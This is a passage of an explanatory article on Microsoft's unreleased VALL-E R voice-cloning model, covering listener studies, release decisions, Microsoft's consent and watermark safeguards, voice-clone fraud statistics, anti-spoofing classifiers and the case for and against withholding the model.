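Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. The researchers cloned 40 VCTK speakers with ElevenLabs and played the clones to 50 people along with real recordings. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the researchers had about four minutes of speech for each clone, and they regenerated clips with obvious flaws. They also removed breaths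 from both the real and the cloned speech.

The same study shows that "as good as real speech" is an unstable standard, because how human real speech seems depends on the synthetic voices heard with it. In another experiment, Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real recordings alongside less convincing synthetic voices that weren't copies of anyone. Listeners judged 81% of the real recordings to be human, up from 62% when the synthetic voices were more convincing. Similar effects could shift the real-speech baseline in tests of VALL-E R and VALL-E 2.

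Neither study tested a VALL-E model, so their results can't be applied directly to those models. They suggest, though, that speech can fall short of human parity and still fool people. Listeners in a comparative test judge one version against another, while someone answering the phone usually has no real recording to compare the voice with. Barrington and colleagues also found that people were worse at spotting clones when the clips were short or the speaker was reading from a script, and the clips in Han and colleagues' test were both short and scripted.

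## Microsoft's decision not to release it

Microsoft has not released VALL-E R and has said little about why. In the paper, Han and colleagues call it purely a research project and say they have no immediate plans to put it into a product or widen access. On the demonstration page, Microsoft labels the material "for research demonstration purposes only" and says it has "no plans to incorporate VALL-E R into a product" or open it to the public.

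Microsoft warns that the model could be misused for "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker", which means fooling either a system that recognises people by their voices, such as a bank's telephone line, or the people who are listening. For real-world use, Microsoft says there should be a procedure to make sure that speakers approve the use of their voices, and a model that detects synthetic speech. For the experiments, the team assumed that the speakers had agreed.

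Microsoft does not say in the paper or on the page that it withheld the model because of these risks. That is a reasonable inference, since the same people gave the warnings and said there were no release plans in the same documents. But there are other possible reasons. Many research models never become products, and Microsoft already had a voice-cloning product to sell.

The ethics statement also looks like standard wording. The passages that Live Science quoted about VALL-E 2 are almost identical, and in the VALL-E R version Microsoft explains where to report abuse, although the public can't use the model. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Microsoft thought VALL-E R was.

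### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase comes from news stories about VALL-E 2 in July 2024, a month after both papers appeared. Live Science put it in a headline and attributed it to scientists, but no scientist quoted in the article uses it. The quoted researchers say they have no plans to release VALL-E 2 and that it "may carry potential risks". The journalist, rather than the researchers, linked the two statements by writing that Microsoft would not release the model because of those risks.

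The OECD monitor lists 18 articles from 10 to 14 July. Mashable, Digital Trends, Tom's Guide and the Mirror all used "too dangerous to release" in their headlines, and NewsBytes went further and called the voices "banned". Lifehacker's headline, "Microsoft Won't Let You Use Its New AI Voice Tool", was closer to the facts. The monitor's summary, labelled as AI-generated, repeats the claim that the developers considered VALL-E 2 too dangerous. The OECD classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody has documented harm from the model.

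Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more careful. He reported in issue 377 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that Microsoft had no plans to release VALL-E 2, and added "(yet)".

### What outsiders can rebuild

Microsoft has not released the trained model, but most of what went into it is public. The paper explains the method, and anyone can download LibriSpeech, EnCodec and the Montreal Forced Aligner. Han and colleagues trained VALL-E R on eight Nvidia V100 processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The V100 dates from 2017, and many university departments could afford to rent eight of them. Withholding the model therefore limits access to the finished product much more than to the knowledge of how to make it.

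Other developers have rebuilt the original VALL-E, which Microsoft also kept closed. Amphion, an open-source project for generating speech and music, trained a version on about 6,000 hours of audiobooks and put it online for anyone to download. It later published a refined version that can generate speech on a computer without a graphics processor. Another developer was still updating *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E* in July 2025.

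Nobody seems to have published a rebuild of VALL-E R. A developer starting from one of these VALL-E versions would have to add the pointer and the merged codes, neither of which requires anything secret. Developers may simply have found newer open models more attractive.

Still, a written method is less useful than a working model. The original code would show, for example, how the team actually calculated the pointer's score. Outsiders also can't check the results. *VALL E Revisited* (2024), a replication study of the first VALL-E, gives as one reason for the work that the closed implementation made that system's abilities hard to verify. The same lack of access makes it hard to resolve the biggest open question about VALL-E R's quality, which is how well it copies a voice. The two sets of similarity scores disagree sharply, and both come from teams that included its developers.

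### The cloning product Microsoft was already selling

Three weeks before the VALL-E R paper appeared, Microsoft made a voice-cloning service called Personal Voice generally available to businesses. QinyingLiao (2024) announced it on 21 May in *Create personalized voices with Azure AI Speech*. Businesses use it to build apps in which people copy their own voices. Since Microsoft was already selling voice cloning, it objected, at most, to providing it without controls.

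According to Microsoft, only eligible customers with an approved use can build on Personal Voice, and each speaker has to record a statement agreeing that the customer may create and use the voice. The recorded statement is harder to get around than a tick box, because a scammer who has found a clip of someone online is unlikely to have a recording of that person giving consent, but the scammer could in principle forge it with another cloning tool.

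The service also adds watermarks, hidden signals in the audio that software can detect. They show that the speech came from Microsoft's service, and Microsoft says they can also identify which voice was used. *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Bohan_Li1, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, reports that in Microsoft's own tests software detected the watermarks with an average accuracy above 99.7%, even after various kinds of audio editing. These safeguards resemble the two that the ethics statement asks for, but the watermark detector recognises only speech from Microsoft's service and can't identify a clone made with another company's tool.

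The same post introduced DragonV2.1, a new model for Personal Voice. It clones a voice from 5 to 90 seconds of audio and speaks in more than 100 language varieties. It generates ten seconds of speech in less than half a second, much faster than VALL-E R, although the two were surely timed on different hardware. Its predecessor had trouble with names and other difficult words, and DragonV2.1 cut the word error rate by an average of 12.8%. Microsoft describes its design only as a transformer, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses anything from VALL-E R.

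Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) describes another cloning model, which came out in June 2026. The model needs 5 to 60 seconds of audio, covers 15 languages and costs $22 per million characters of text. Customers still have to apply for access to the cloning feature and upload a recording of the speaker's consent, the same basic rules Microsoft had two years earlier.

### VibeVoice, the model Microsoft did release

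By contrast, Microsoft openly released VibeVoice, a system for long conversations such as podcasts, on 25 August 2025, according to its notes (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The system can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers, and a user can clone a voice by supplying a recording.

Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not say what they had done. In an earlier version of the notice, preserved in a copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a condition no freely downloadable model could meet. In the current notice, Microsoft drops that condition and says only that it has removed the speech-generation code.

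By then it was too late to recall the model. *vibevoice-models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, traces its copy of the larger version to an upload on 4 September, the day before the announcement. VibeVoice's licence allows such copies. Another copy, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, comes with instructions for cloning a voice. Its terms forbid impersonating anyone without recorded consent, but nobody checks for that consent. Microsoft still links to the smaller version.

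Microsoft listed these safeguards for VibeVoice: a spoken disclaimer in every recording, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests to help it spot abuse. But Microsoft receives no requests to log when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computer. The company can refuse a Personal Voice customer or close an account, but it gave up that control over VibeVoice as soon as it released the model.

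Microsoft continued to release open speech models. In December 2025 it released a smaller VibeVoice model that generates speech in real time, with ready-made voices in ten languages, and in January 2026 it released a speech recognizer.

### How much harm voice clones do

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, victims filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to online crime that year. Only a small part of it clearly involved cloned voices:

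| Type of fraud | AI-linked losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million |
| Business email fraud | $30 million |
| Fake technical support | $19 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million |
| Distress scams with a cloned family voice | just over $5 million |

Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency and asks for money, make up less than 1% of the AI-linked total, though they get a lot of attention. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a recent case. Voice clones also contribute to other categories, such as business email fraud, where a phone call in the chief executive's voice may back up a fake request for payment. The figures don't show how often this happens.

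The true losses are probably higher than $5 million, because the FBI counts a case as AI-linked only if the victim mentions AI, and a victim who never suspects a clone won't. Some victims may instead blame AI for a good human impression, but that seems less common. The figure can't show how fast the problem is growing, because the FBI has no comparable figure for 2024.

Impersonation can also do damage that doesn't appear in fraud statistics. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, recalls that in 2025 someone impersonated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Two days before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters got automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. A consultant said the fake had cost him $150. The calls came about five months before the VALL-E R paper, so cheap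 cloning was already available for misuse. Nobody has linked any of these cases to a VALL-E model.

Voice identification systems can use an anti-spoofing model, a classifier that tries to tell genuine recordings from fakes. *CodecFake* (2024) describes tests of these classifiers on speech from VALL-E and two related Microsoft systems. Classifiers trained on ASVspoof, a standard collection of fake speech from older synthesizers, did poorly. Others were trained on speech that the researchers had passed through publicly available codecs, and the best two had equal error rates of 0.4% and 0.53% on VALL-E's speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a classifier misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech.

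Classifiers trained on older fakes can fail against this kind of system, but new training data can largely fix the problem. The result is encouraging, though it doesn't show how well the classifiers would work on a noisy phone line or against a scammer who alters the audio to avoid detection.

*CodecFake* does not cover VALL-E R. The best clue to how well the model could fool voice identification is its similarity score, because the networks that produce such scores come from the same line of research as voice identification systems. In Meng and colleagues' test, VALL-E R scored well below VALL-E. A system that accepted only close matches would probably reject VALL-E R's speech more often than VALL-E's. On this evidence, VALL-E R would have been a poor choice for a criminal trying to get past a bank's voice check.

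### Was withholding it the right choice?

One argument for withholding the model is that it gives banks, phone companies and the public time to prepare. There is only modest historical support for this. In 2019 Dessa, a Toronto startup, built a copy of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice and kept the model private, warning that someone could use such technology to impersonate a politician and sway an election. As Croucher notes, the Biden calls happened anyway. They came five years later, but nobody can say how much of that delay was due to Dessa's decision.

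Clark argues that the delay may be short because a technology sometimes spreads less through the original model than through the proof that it can be done. Microsoft had shown that three seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice, so he expected others to put the capability to use soon. By this reasoning, publishing the paper had much of the same effect as releasing the model would have had. Clark was writing about VALL-E 2, but his point applies at least as well to VALL-E R, which needs less training data.

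A better argument is that a release can't be undone. Microsoft found misuse of VibeVoice within eleven days of releasing it, and copies of the larger model are still online. The counterargument is that other companies already sold voice cloning, so one more model would add little. In July 2025, Microsoft compared DragonV2.1 with two unnamed competitors in English and found it better by only a little over 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

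But a company that sells voice cloning as a service can ask for consent and cut off customers who abuse it, while a free download allows neither. VALL-E R should therefore be compared with other free models. Releasing it in 2024 would have added something, because it was fast and made few word errors. It would not have added much, though, because it seems to copy voices weakly and people could already easily download rebuilds of VALL-E.

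Withholding VALL-E R also keeps it from people it might help. Microsoft suggests that it could create speech for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Personal Voice can meet some of the same needs, but only through a business that has applied for access and pays for it.

Withholding the model also makes work harder for people who build defences, because they need examples of what they are defending against. *CodecFake* suggests that this problem is smaller than it sounds, since its best classifiers learned to detect VALL-E's speech without access to the model. *CodecFake+* (2025) extends the approach to training data from 31 open codecs and test speech from 17 generators. Classifiers trained on a balanced mix of codecs did better than ones trained only on speech from actual generators. Researchers still needed speech from actual generators to test the classifiers,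 however, and a few demonstration clips chosen by the developers are a poor sample.

Microsoft could have met much of that need without releasing the model. A few thousand recordings generated by VALL-E R, with the speakers' consent, would have let outsiders test their detectors and check the disputed similarity scores, and nobody could have used the recordings alone to make a new voice say whatever they liked. Microsoft could also have given outside researchers supervised access. Dessa's team, now part of the payments company Block, took a step toward this in October 2026, when it presented a new conversational speech model as a research preview and publicly invited safety researchers to examine it.
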